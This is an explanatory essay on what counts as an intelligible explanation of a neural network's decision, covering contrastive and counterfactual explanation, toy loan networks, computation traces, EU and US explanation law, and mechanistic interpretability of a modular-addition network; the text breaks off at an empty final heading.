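# What counts as an intelligible explanation of a neural network's decision, and whether a structured record of the decision can serve

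## What people ask when they ask why a network decided

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit many examples. *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* (Grimsley) lists loans, parole and the diagnosis of mental disorders among the decisions that AI systems now help to make. An engineer can follow every step of such a computation and still be unable to give a useful answer to someone who asks why it produced its result. The field of explainable AI works on this problem. According to Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, most of its researchers rely on their own intuition of what a good explanation is, although philosophers and psychologists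 have long studied the question.

Credit refusals are a convenient first case because American law already requires lenders to explain them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty applies even when a complex algorithm prevents the lender from identifying the reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty in the regulation predates the circular and is not among the core changes of April 2026 listed in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

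### A refusal in numbers

Suppose a lender uses a tiny network to decide on loan applications (the figures here are invented). The network takes four inputs: yearly income and existing debt (both in thousands of dollars), missed payments over the past two years, and years at the current address. Each of three neurons multiplies some inputs by fixed numbers, adds a constant and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. A last step combines the three results into a score, and the lender approves any application that scores zero or more. One applicant earns 40, owes 20, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for three years.

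| Unit | Fixed arithmetic | Result for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.5 × income − 0.25 × debt − 5 | 20 − 5 − 5 = 10 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.25 × debt + 4 × missed payments − 1 | 5 + 8 − 1 = 12 |
| Neuron 3 | years at address − 10 | 3 − 10 = −7, so 0 |
| Score | neuron 1 − neuron 2 + 0.5 × neuron 3 | 10 − 12 + 0 = −2 |

The multipliers and constants in the middle column are the network's *weights*. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every applicant. The results on the right are *activations*, which the network computes separately for each application. The decision is the refusal that follows from a score of −2. Large networks have billions of weights instead of eleven, but they use the same two kinds of number.

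Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans; Woodward uses both terms in *Explanation*. It helps to fix the explanandum first, because similar questions, such as "Why is the score −2?" and "Why did the lender refuse?", can need different explanations. With an income of 41, the score would be −1.5 and the lender would still refuse, so the extra thousand affects the score but is irrelevant to the refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates the same point with a broken window. Many physical details affect exactly how the glass shatters, but most of them are irrelevant if the question is only whether it shatters.

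The understanding a reader gains is a third thing, separate from both. A person can learn nothing from a correct explanation. She can also feel enlightened without good reason. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, cite a finding by Koehler that people think a claim is more likely to be true once someone has presented an explanation for it. A reader's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good, and what she can do with the explanation afterwards is better evidence.

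### Why this and not that

Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. The finding he stresses most is that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else they expected. A question of the form "why this and not that?" is a *contrastive question*. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the event that occurred the fact and the alternative that did not the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) credits Garfinkel with what seems to be the first case, made in 1981, for the idea that why-questions are contrastive.

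Speakers often leave out the foil, but the right answer depends on it, so the same refusal can have two correct explanations with nothing in common. Suppose the applicant's neighbour has the same income, debt and years at her address, but only one missed payment. The neighbour's score is 10 − 8 = 2, and the lender approves her. The answer to "why me and not my neighbour?" is the second missed payment. Suppose also that the same network approved the applicant a year ago, when she had already missed the two payments and earned the same, but owed 12 instead of 20. Her score then was 12 − 10 = 2. The answer to "why now and not last year?" is the new debt.

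Miller gives an example of an answer that works for one foil but not another. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for either. Similarly, income played a part in the refusal, but it doesn't answer the question about the neighbour, because both women earn 40.

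Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. To explain why a program labelled an image as a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to point out that the animal has six legs and a spider has eight. The explanation can leave out the eyes, wings and stinger. Lipton argues, in a point *Explainable AI* (2017) also takes up, that the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases and may not even know all the causes of the event. But someone has to find out which foil the questioner has in mind. Assuming the question is "why a beetle rather than not a beetle?" does not help, because on Lipton's analysis answering it again requires every cause.

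Not everyone accepts that all why-questions are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some are plain questions of fact, which people ask out of curiosity and which call for an unbroken causal chain. Most of the evidence is also about people explaining things to other people. It is partly an inference that they want the same from machines, though Lim and Dey found in a series of user studies that people commonly asked software "why not?" The evidence supports little more than the claim that most why-questions are contrastive, but that is enough to cover a refused loan, where the applicant hoped for approval.

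### What would have changed the outcome

A difference between two cases explains something only if it affected the outcome. The philosopher James Woodward built his account of explanation on this requirement. On older accounts, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected under the circumstances. Woodward (1997) requires an explanation to show also how the event would have changed if the circumstances had changed, and so to answer a range of what he calls "what if things had been different" questions.

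The underlying notion of a *cause* is that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. Hitchcock and Woodward require that an intervention affect the outcome only through the factor under study. For example, the strength of the electric field around a charged wire depends on the wire's charge density and shape, so these belong in the explanation. The wire's colour does not, because painting the wire would not change the field.

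Anyone can intervene cleanly on the toy network by changing one input, holding the other three fixed and running it again. An income of 44 instead of 40, or a debt of 16, brings the score to zero, and the lender approves. One missed payment fewer adds four points. Changing the years at the address to any value from zero to ten makes no difference, like changing the colour of the wire, and the score stays at −2. Fourteen years, however, would bring approval. An answer to a what-if question holds over some range of changes, and a careful explainer states the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this limit for a spring, whose pull grows in proportion to its extension until someone stretches it too far and it breaks.

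A counterfactual explanation lists input changes that would have reversed a decision. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats it as contrastive because it points to changes that would have led to another outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) objects that people often conflate the two, since a counterfactual concerns small changes to the input and a contrast concerns the difference between two outcomes. The distinction blurs when a lender can only say yes or no, but it returns when the lender can also offer a smaller loan or pass the file to a human officer, because "why did you refuse me?" then has several foils.

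### Causes and reasons

"Why?" is also ambiguous between two questions that Daniel Dennett calls "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for a purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll. Both questions make sense for the refusal. The answer to "how come?" is that these inputs and these weights produced a score of −2. The answer to "what for?" is presumably that the refusal is meant to keep the lender from making loans that borrowers will not repay.

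A causal explanation identifies what produced the output, while an explanation by reasons identifies what counted in its favour. A *reason*, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, is "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action. Even in a person, what favours an action may not be what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, and an honest minister introduces it for that reason. A corrupt minister introduces the same tax because her husband sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity still counts in favour of the tax, but it does not explain why she introduced it.

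The same problem arises in lending. A debt of half a year's income counts in favour of refusing an applicant a loan, but another network might ignore debt and refuse her because of her postcode. A loan officer who then cited her debt would be giving a respectable reason for the refusal while misstating why the network refused her. Biran and Cotton, whose terms Miller adopts, call such an answer a justification, meaning that it shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was reached.

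Donald Davidson, however, argued in 1963 that the reasons for which people act are causes of what they do. His argument relies on cases in which someone has two good reasons and acts on only one. For example, a man may vacuum early because he will have no time later, while knowing that the noise will also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Both considerations favour vacuuming early, so that fact alone cannot settle which one he acted on. If Davidson is right, an explanation by reasons includes a causal claim, which can be false even when every reason given is a good one.

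### Three readers

The *affected person* wants to know whether the lender had its facts right, what she could change before she applies again, and whether she has grounds to object. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will help with the first question. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data behind a refusal and let them correct errors. If the second missed payment in the toy case is a clerical error, these rights are all the applicant needs.

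An *engineer* cares more about the pattern across thousands of applicants than about any one of them. Weld and Bansal describe a medical model, designed to be readable, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Its terms implausibly showed asthma lowering the risk. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and concluded that asthma patients had probably fared better because they received prompt and aggressive treatment. Although the model was highly accurate on its test data, it would have badly underestimated the danger to untreated asthmatics. A similar problem arises in lending, where the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). To find and repair such a fault, the engineer needs to know which part of the system to change. In *Mechanistic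 Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say that a main virtue of explanations that describe a mechanism is that they help people intervene in this way. They also distinguish explanations for theorists from those for lay audiences.

The third reader is the *overseer of an autonomous agent*, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Miller's example is a search-and-rescue robot that has to search, take pictures, deliver first-aid packages and return to refuel. Its overseer will often ask about goals, or why it took one action and not another, and the answer may depend on whether the planning program minimises cost or time. Fox and colleagues, who work on such programs, phrase the typical challenge as "Why didn't you do something else (that I would have done)?" This foil comes from the overseer's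 own plan. She may also need the answer while there is still time to stop the robot, a pressure the applicant and the engineer don't usually face.

### Four tests and two candidates

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the decision, not only the outcome. The official commentary to Regulation B, quoted in CUInsight's *Fair lending obligations and decision-making algorithms*, sets a legal version of this test by requiring that a lender's stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Grimsley describes a system that fails the test by design. Harrison and colleagues recorded people explaining their own moves in the video game Frogger, then trained a network on those remarks to comment on another network's play. The comments sounded natural, but they were what a human player might have said in that position and did not describe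 the playing network's internal state.

An explanation is *intelligible* if its intended reader can follow it and use it to answer further questions about the decision. Weld and Bansal propose a similar measure, the degree to which a user can predict how changing a feature would change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. This doesn't require running the whole model in one's head. An applicant who knows that each missed payment lowers her score by four points can predict the effect of one fewer without computing her score. Weld and Bansal also see a tension between short explanations and accurate ones, so making an explanation more intelligible may make it less faithful.

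The remaining tests are whether the explanation *answers what-if questions* and gives the range over which its answers hold, and whether the reader can use it to *contest the decision* by showing that an input was wrong or arguing that a factor should not have counted. An explanation can pass some of the four tests and fail others. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is true of the applicant and easy to follow, but she can do nothing with it. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) notes that this statement is insufficient under Regulation B. The Colorado disclosure would let her correct a wrong entry, but a list of data alone would not show her whether a lower debt would have changed the decision.

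The two candidates for meeting these tests are the network's own numbers and a decision record. The numbers are the weights and activations that produced the decision, either raw or analyzed. A decision record is a formal representation of a choice's options, constraints and criteria, together with the rule that selects an option.

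## Whether a list of weights and activations is an explanation

A *computation trace* is the complete, raw list of steps, weights and activations by which a network turns one input into its output. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a list explains a decision, partly because they mean different things by "explain".

### A network small enough to read in full

Suppose another lender's network takes only two inputs, an applicant's income (x1) and her debt (x2), both in tens of thousands of dollars. The network has two neurons, h1 and h2. Like the earlier lender's neurons, each replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU.

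- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- output = h1 − h2

The lender approves if the output is at least 0. The network has six weights, each 1 or −1, and no added constants. The trace below is for an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 5.

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | ReLU(3 − 5) = ReLU(−2) | 0 |
| h2 | ReLU(5 − 3) = ReLU(2) | 2 |
| Output | 0 − 2 | −2 |
| Decision | −2 is below 0 | refusal |

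The same equations can be reduced to a much shorter description. If income is at least as large as debt, h1 equals x1 − x2 and h2 is 0, so the output is x1 − x2, which is zero or more. If debt is larger, h1 is 0 and h2 equals x2 − x1, so the output is −(x2 − x1), which equals x1 − x2 and is negative. The output is therefore always income minus debt, and one sentence describes the whole network: approve if income is at least debt.

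A reader who has the sentence can work out the decision for every applicant, while the table covers only one. She can see that this applicant, with an income of 3 and a debt of 5, would be approved if the income rose to 5 or the debt fell to 3. She can also see that only the gap between the two amounts counts, so someone with an income of 13 and a debt of 15 gets the same −2. Knowing the rule, an applicant could reasonably object that it compares one year's income with total debt and so would refuse many people who have a mortgage.

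The sentence also omits details that don't affect any decision. If an engineer multiplies all six weights by ten, the results in the trace change to 0, 20 and −200, but the lender approves and refuses the same people. If she deletes h1, the output becomes −h2, which is zero when income is at least debt and negative otherwise, so no decision changes. If she deletes h2 instead, the network approves everybody. The table has a row for h1 and a row for h2, but it doesn't show that only h2 is needed for the decisions.

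For some purposes, though, the trace is better. An engineer who finds the network approving everybody needs to know that h2 has failed, and the sentence doesn't mention h2. The trace also contains the information in the sentence, because the proof above used only the equations, which are part of the trace. The activations alone would not be enough, because the results 0, 2 and −2 would also fit a network that refuses anyone who owes more than 4.

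The reader of a trace has to supply the derivation, and this gets harder as networks grow. The proof depended on working out which neurons can be active together. Two neurons allow at most four combinations, but a thousand allow up to 2^1000, a 302-digit number. Many of these combinations may never occur, but nobody could check them one at a time.

### The case that the trace explains

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that neural networks are already explainable, however large they are. It relies on models of explanation that philosophers of science have developed since the 1940s. Each model specifies what an explanation must contain and how it must connect to what it explains, but none limits its length.

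The oldest is Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's *deductive-nomological* model. In this model, an explanation is a sound deductive argument that needs at least one law or law-like statement among its premises. For example, a steel bearing moves across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. The tiny network fits this pattern. Its equations and approval threshold hold for every applicant, so they can serve as the law-like premises. The refusal follows from these premises and the facts that the applicant earns 3 and owes 5.

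Wesley Salmon's *causal-mechanical* model requires an explanation to cite the causal processes and interactions that led to the event. For example, noise-cancelling works because two sound waves, one inverted, meet and interfere. In the network, the 2 from h2 reaches the output and pulls it below zero. The *new mechanist* model, which goes back to work by Machamer, Darden and Craver, among others, requires an explanation to describe the entities and activities that regularly bring the event about, with no gaps between the starting condition and the final one. Textbook diagrams of protein synthesis do this, and so does a diagram of the network with its inputs, neurons and output.

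Erasmus and colleagues apply these models to a medical system that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital developed. It sorts mammograms into four categories of breast tissue (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense), because dense tissue is an independent risk factor for breast cancer. The system uses a ResNet-18 network, whose first 17 layers process the image and whose last layer classifies it. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on another 8,977. It agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across the four categories, and 87% when the choice was only between dense and non-dense. In later use at the hospital, the figures were 90% and 94%.

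Erasmus and colleagues' deductive explanation of why the system classified one image as dense would list the numbers that encode the image, the weights and connections in every layer, and the resulting output. It would also include the rule that the system assigns an image to the most probable class. This list is a computation trace, and the classification follows from it. In a causal-mechanical explanation, the causal processes are the image's entry into the network and each layer's operations, and the causal interactions are the signals that pass between layers.

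The new mechanist explanation requires choosing a level of description. One could describe the system as a single step from image to category, as neurons exchanging signals, or as electrical circuits in a computer. Erasmus and colleagues stop at the neurons because a description of a mechanism normally ends at parts that a discipline takes as unproblematic. Nothing suggests that the circuits affect how the system classifies tissue.

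They also use a fourth model, Hempel's *inductive-statistical* one, in which a statistical law makes the event probable. For example, a patient's mutated BRCA1 gene can help to explain her breast cancer because the mutation raises the probability of the disease. In the case of the mammogram system, an explanation of this kind uses the training procedure and the training images to show why the system is usually right. That is a good answer for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system. But it explains a different fact from the other three, and doesn't help a patient who asks why the system classified her image as dense.

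The central claim of Erasmus and colleagues is that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it becomes. Suppose a conclusion follows from one law and some observations. If we replace the law with a hundred narrower laws that together entail it, the conclusion still follows. Similarly, a causal process with a million steps is still a causal process, and a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. Extra complexity may make an explanation worse, or even bad, but the event remains explainable.

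Erasmus and colleagues argue that greater accuracy can make a system harder to understand, and that many people in machine learning misdescribe this problem when they say more accurate systems are usually less explainable. They take from recent philosophy the claims that understanding an event requires having an explanation of it, and that it also requires something that depends on the person. For the philosopher Henk de Regt, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who knows the rule "approve if income is at least debt" can see at once that more debt never helps an applicant. Someone who has only the trace has to calculate, but she may still have an explanation, since an explanation can exist without anyone understanding it.

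The deductive model gives this case its weakest support because it counts too many deductions as explanations. The tiny network's output is always income minus debt, so we can deduce from the output (−2) and the debt (5) that the applicant's income is 3. This deduction is sound and uses the same law-like premises as before, but the network's output doesn't explain what she earns. Philosophers call this the problem of asymmetry. The causal-mechanical and new mechanist models avoid it because the computation runs only from the inputs to the output.

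Irrelevant premises are another familiar problem. Salt dissolves in water even if someone has put a hex on it, so an explanation that mentions the hex is still a valid deduction. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant premises make an explanation markedly worse, though it remains an explanation, and they hold that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way. The tiny network gives some reason to doubt this. Neuron h1 affects the size of the output for some applicants but never affects whether the lender approves them. If the decision is what needs explaining, the line about h1 is irrelevant, and the list for a large network may contain many more such lines.

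### The case that it explains badly

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the trace of a network's computation as a formal proof. If the network computes a function f and turns the input x into the output y, the trace proves that f(x) = y. They call the trace the "straightforward explanation" and note that every network has one for every input, but that it is typically not a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

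The trace proves to the refused applicant that f(3, 5) = −2, but she has the lender's letter and doesn't doubt that the network refused her. She wants to know what in her application led to the refusal, and the proof only confirms the result. The trace could still help her by showing the inputs. If she really owes 2, she can see that the lender used the wrong figure.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi use them to show what is missing from a list of weights and activations. The *computational* level describes the goal of the computation and why it is appropriate. The *algorithmic* level describes the procedure and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The *implementation* level describes how a physical system carries out the procedure. For the tiny network, the goal is to determine whether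 an applicant owes more than she earns. The procedure is to compute the excess of income over debt and the excess of debt over income, then subtract one from the other. The multiplications by 1 and −1, and the hardware that performs them, belong to the implementation level.

A trace belongs to the implementation level, where researchers already know essentially everything about a network and can read or change any number in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. Yet researchers still don't understand how large networks do what they do. Publishing more numbers won't solve this, because researchers aren't short of data, as they often are in other sciences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead look for compact descriptions in terms of the features a network has learned, because they regard good explanations as a form of compression.

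Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that a proof can convince people without explaining anything. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces a listener that a statement is true while giving her no insight into why. They make this comparison for systems that issue predictions without reasons. A trace is different because nothing in it is hidden, but the difference may be small for a person faced with millions of numbers. She can have a computer check that every step is correct, and she will then be sure of the output without knowing any more about the reasons for it.

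Pragmatic accounts of explanation, such as those of Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, hold that whether something counts as an explanation depends partly on its audience. On some versions, an explanation succeeds only if it gives its audience understanding. The trace of the mammogram system would then fail as an explanation for nearly everyone. This requirement matches how people ordinarily talk, since a teacher whose whole class is lost has arguably not explained the theorem. But it also implies, awkwardly, that the trace of the tiny network would explain the refusal to an applicant who knows some algebra but not to her neighbour who doesn't, although the document and the decision are the same.

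Erasmus and colleagues reply that one can choose whichever model of explanation suits the occasion without making the audience part of the definition. They add that pragmatists accept the same basic structure, in which some process connects an explanans to an explanandum, and only attach further conditions to it. They keep explanation and understanding apart mainly for a practical reason, which is that the distinction shows where the difficulty lies. If a doctor cannot follow the trace of a mammogram classification, she needs the same facts about the network in a form she can use.

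### How much of the dispute is about the word

If we set aside the word "explanation", Ayonrinde and Jaburi barely disagree with Erasmus and colleagues about the trace itself. They can all accept that the trace entails the output, that it records the steps that produced it, that hardly anyone can use the trace of a large network, and that someone has to turn it into something more readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi even call the trace an explanation, though usually a poor one, and Erasmus and colleagues allow that it may be a bad one.

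Erasmus and colleagues call the remaining work *interpretation*, which means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both −1 and 1 give 1. For positive inputs, the simpler rule "the output equals the input" is enough. They call this interpretation local because it covers only some of the cases that the original explanation covered. The rule "approve if income is at least debt" restates the tiny approval network exactly for every applicant, so it loses no accuracy or scope.

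Exact restatements this short are rare for useful networks. Common substitutes are a simple model that imitates the network near one input, and a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) trained to imitate it on all inputs. A tree can in principle match a network as closely as one likes, but Erasmus and colleagues report that the trees tend to become very large in practice. Cutting a tree down makes it easier to read but less accurate. Erasmus and colleagues also warn that someone who understands one description may not understand an equivalent one, just as a person may understand a sentence in English but not its translation.

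One disagreement remains after the change of vocabulary, over Woodward's demand that explanations answer what-if questions. Erasmus and colleagues grant that his account may help with relevance, but they refuse to make it a condition of explainability, partly because it asks for explanations that are "deeper or more satisfying", which they treat as a pragmatic matter. But a debt of 3 would have brought approval, and h1 makes no difference to any decision. These facts depend on the tiny network, not on the reader of its trace. A list that leaves the reader to work them out is less informative as an explanation of the decision, for any reader.

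The raw trace is therefore faithful in the strictest sense, but it is little help with what-if questions. Answering each one requires running the network again, and a single run doesn't show the range of inputs over which its answer holds. How intelligible the trace is depends on the network's size and the reader's skill. An applicant can use it to correct a wrong input, but she can hardly use it to argue that the lender gave a factor too much weight unless someone first works out the combined effect of the network's weights.

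### What European law requires

Whether a list of weights and activations counts as an explanation matters when someone has a legal duty to explain. If it does, a company could meet that duty by sending the customer millions of numbers. The EU Court of Justice ruled this out under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

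An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that made the assessment, gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this information was not enough. In the tiny network, income and debt also have weights of equal size, and an applicant could not tell from that fact why the lender refused her.

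CK then asked the Administrative Court in Vienna to enforce that ruling, and the court asked an expert what the company had to disclose. The expert's list, which came close to a trace, included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

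The Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which first considered the purpose of an explanation. The GDPR gives people the right to express their point of view on a fully automated decision and to contest it (paragraph 55). They cannot fully exercise these rights unless they understand the reasons for the decision (56). The Court concluded that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result (57). The company must give her a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (58 and 66).

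Under paragraph 59, a company does not meet this duty by simply sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the decision in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court cites official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision (60). The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used, and the company must provide one even if its system is complex (61).

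The Court also suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result (62). This is close to Woodward's requirement. The lender with the tiny network could meet it in one sentence by telling the applicant that an income of 5 or a debt of 3 would have led to approval.

A short explanation must still concern the procedure the company "actually applied". The Vienna court had found clear indications that the information CK received contradicted the facts (27). According to that information, her credit standing was very good, whereas the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month. The Court of Justice left the Vienna court to establish whether this was so. If it was, the company would have to explain how the actual profiling reached its result, and the difference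 between that result and the one it gave CK (65).

CK could see the contradiction because she knew the operator had refused her. A false explanation that was consistent with the refusal would have been much harder for her to detect, and the raw numbers may still be useful in such a case. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see (76). An authority that has the formula could run it on CK's data and compare the result with what the company told her.

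Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can also cover a decision by an official who relies on a score. A trace would be a poor answer even if she could read it, because it ends at the network's output and doesn't show what the official did next.

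It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 regulation, postponed parts of the Act. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. For Annex III systems, the postponement to 2 December 2027 covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is outside that chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026.

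However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. Under Article 111(2), if a system is on the market before the date those rules apply, the Act generally binds the organisations that provide or use it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. Together, these provisions seem to leave Article 86 with little practical effect before December 2027, although a court might read them differently.

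The GDPR right that CK relied on does not depend on any of these dates. The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation.

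## How features and circuits shorten the account of a computation

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains networks by finding the features and circuits that cause their outputs. Its explanations leave out most of the computation trace. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often across many neurons. A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out one task, described as features and the connections between them. A good description of a circuit covers many inputs in a few lines, but someone has to find it and check that the network works that way.

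### From activations to a circuit

Researchers usually start by looking for features. They can collect the inputs that activate a single neuron most strongly, but in language models many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common remedy is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this method builds in an assumption about the network, because it looks only for features that add together in this way and are inactive most of the time.

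A pattern of activations can accompany a property without being the network's representation of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representation from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so removing it worsens performance, and a researcher must be able to mislead the network by copying the pattern from one run into another. Suppose a pattern in a lender's network tends to appear when applicants have missed payments. If erasing the pattern changes no decisions, the network doesn't use it. If copying it into the run of an applicant with no missed payments lowers her score, it probably does represent missed payments.

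Features alone don't explain an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that features describe activations in isolation, whereas many behaviours arise from components working together across layers. So researchers also look for the connections between components. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises rectangles. Some parts might detect edges, others right angles, and a last part would check that there are four right angles. A large network contains too many possible circuits to try them all, so researchers test components individually and keep those that carry the relevant information from input to output.

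Researchers then test the proposed circuit by intervening on the network. In an *ablation*, they delete a component or replace its activations with zero or an average. If they have found the right circuit, the network should still do the task when they ablate everything else, and fail when they ablate the circuit. They can also change an activation and compare the network's output with the output they predicted from their explanation.

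### A network that adds by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete explanations of this kind. It studies a small network that had learned to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, with 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly.

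They found that it does this with trigonometry:

1. It converts each number into the sine and cosine of an angle, at several frequencies. At frequency k, each unit is worth k/113 of a full turn.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine for the sum, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For every possible answer, it turns back by that answer and computes the cosine of the angle that is left. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.
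4. It adds up the cosines from all the frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

A 12-hour clock shows why the network needs more than one frequency. On this clock, 9 + 5 should give 2. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees at frequency 1 and 150 degrees at frequency 5.

| Possible answer | Cosine at frequency 1 | Cosine at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
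| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

At frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbour. With both frequencies, it scores 1 higher than the best wrong answer. The network for 113 uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With any one of them alone, the right answer would score 1 and some wrong answer would score 0.998.

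This account can answer contrastive questions, such as why the network outputs 7 rather than 8 for 100 + 20 modulo 113. Rotating by the angle for 100 and then by the angle for 20 ends exactly at the angle for 7 at all five frequencies. It misses the angle for 8 by about 45, 112, 131, 134 and 166 degrees. If all five frequencies had equal weight, 7 would score 5 and 8 would score about −2. A reader can repeat this calculation for any pair of numbers.

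Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence that the network computes this way. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent where the network first encodes its inputs, and it made significant use of only five of those later. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activations.

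Ablations supported the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, the network's loss, a measure of error, rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output scores greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts the explanation omits were slightly harmful.

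The explanation also helped to show why the network improved suddenly during training. The network memorised its training examples early on, then suddenly started to get new pairs right after about 10,000 passes through them, a phenomenon called *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues measured how well it would do with only the five frequencies, and without them. They found that the rotation circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, which the test results alone would not have shown. The sudden improvement came later, while training was removing the memorised answers.

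Nanda and colleagues say that analyzing a small network with a single task took a lot of manual work. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that some networks add using a different algorithm, called "pizza", and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract algorithm that such networks share. The rotation account is only a hypothesis about a particular network until someone has checked that network.

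### Shorter, but still about the network

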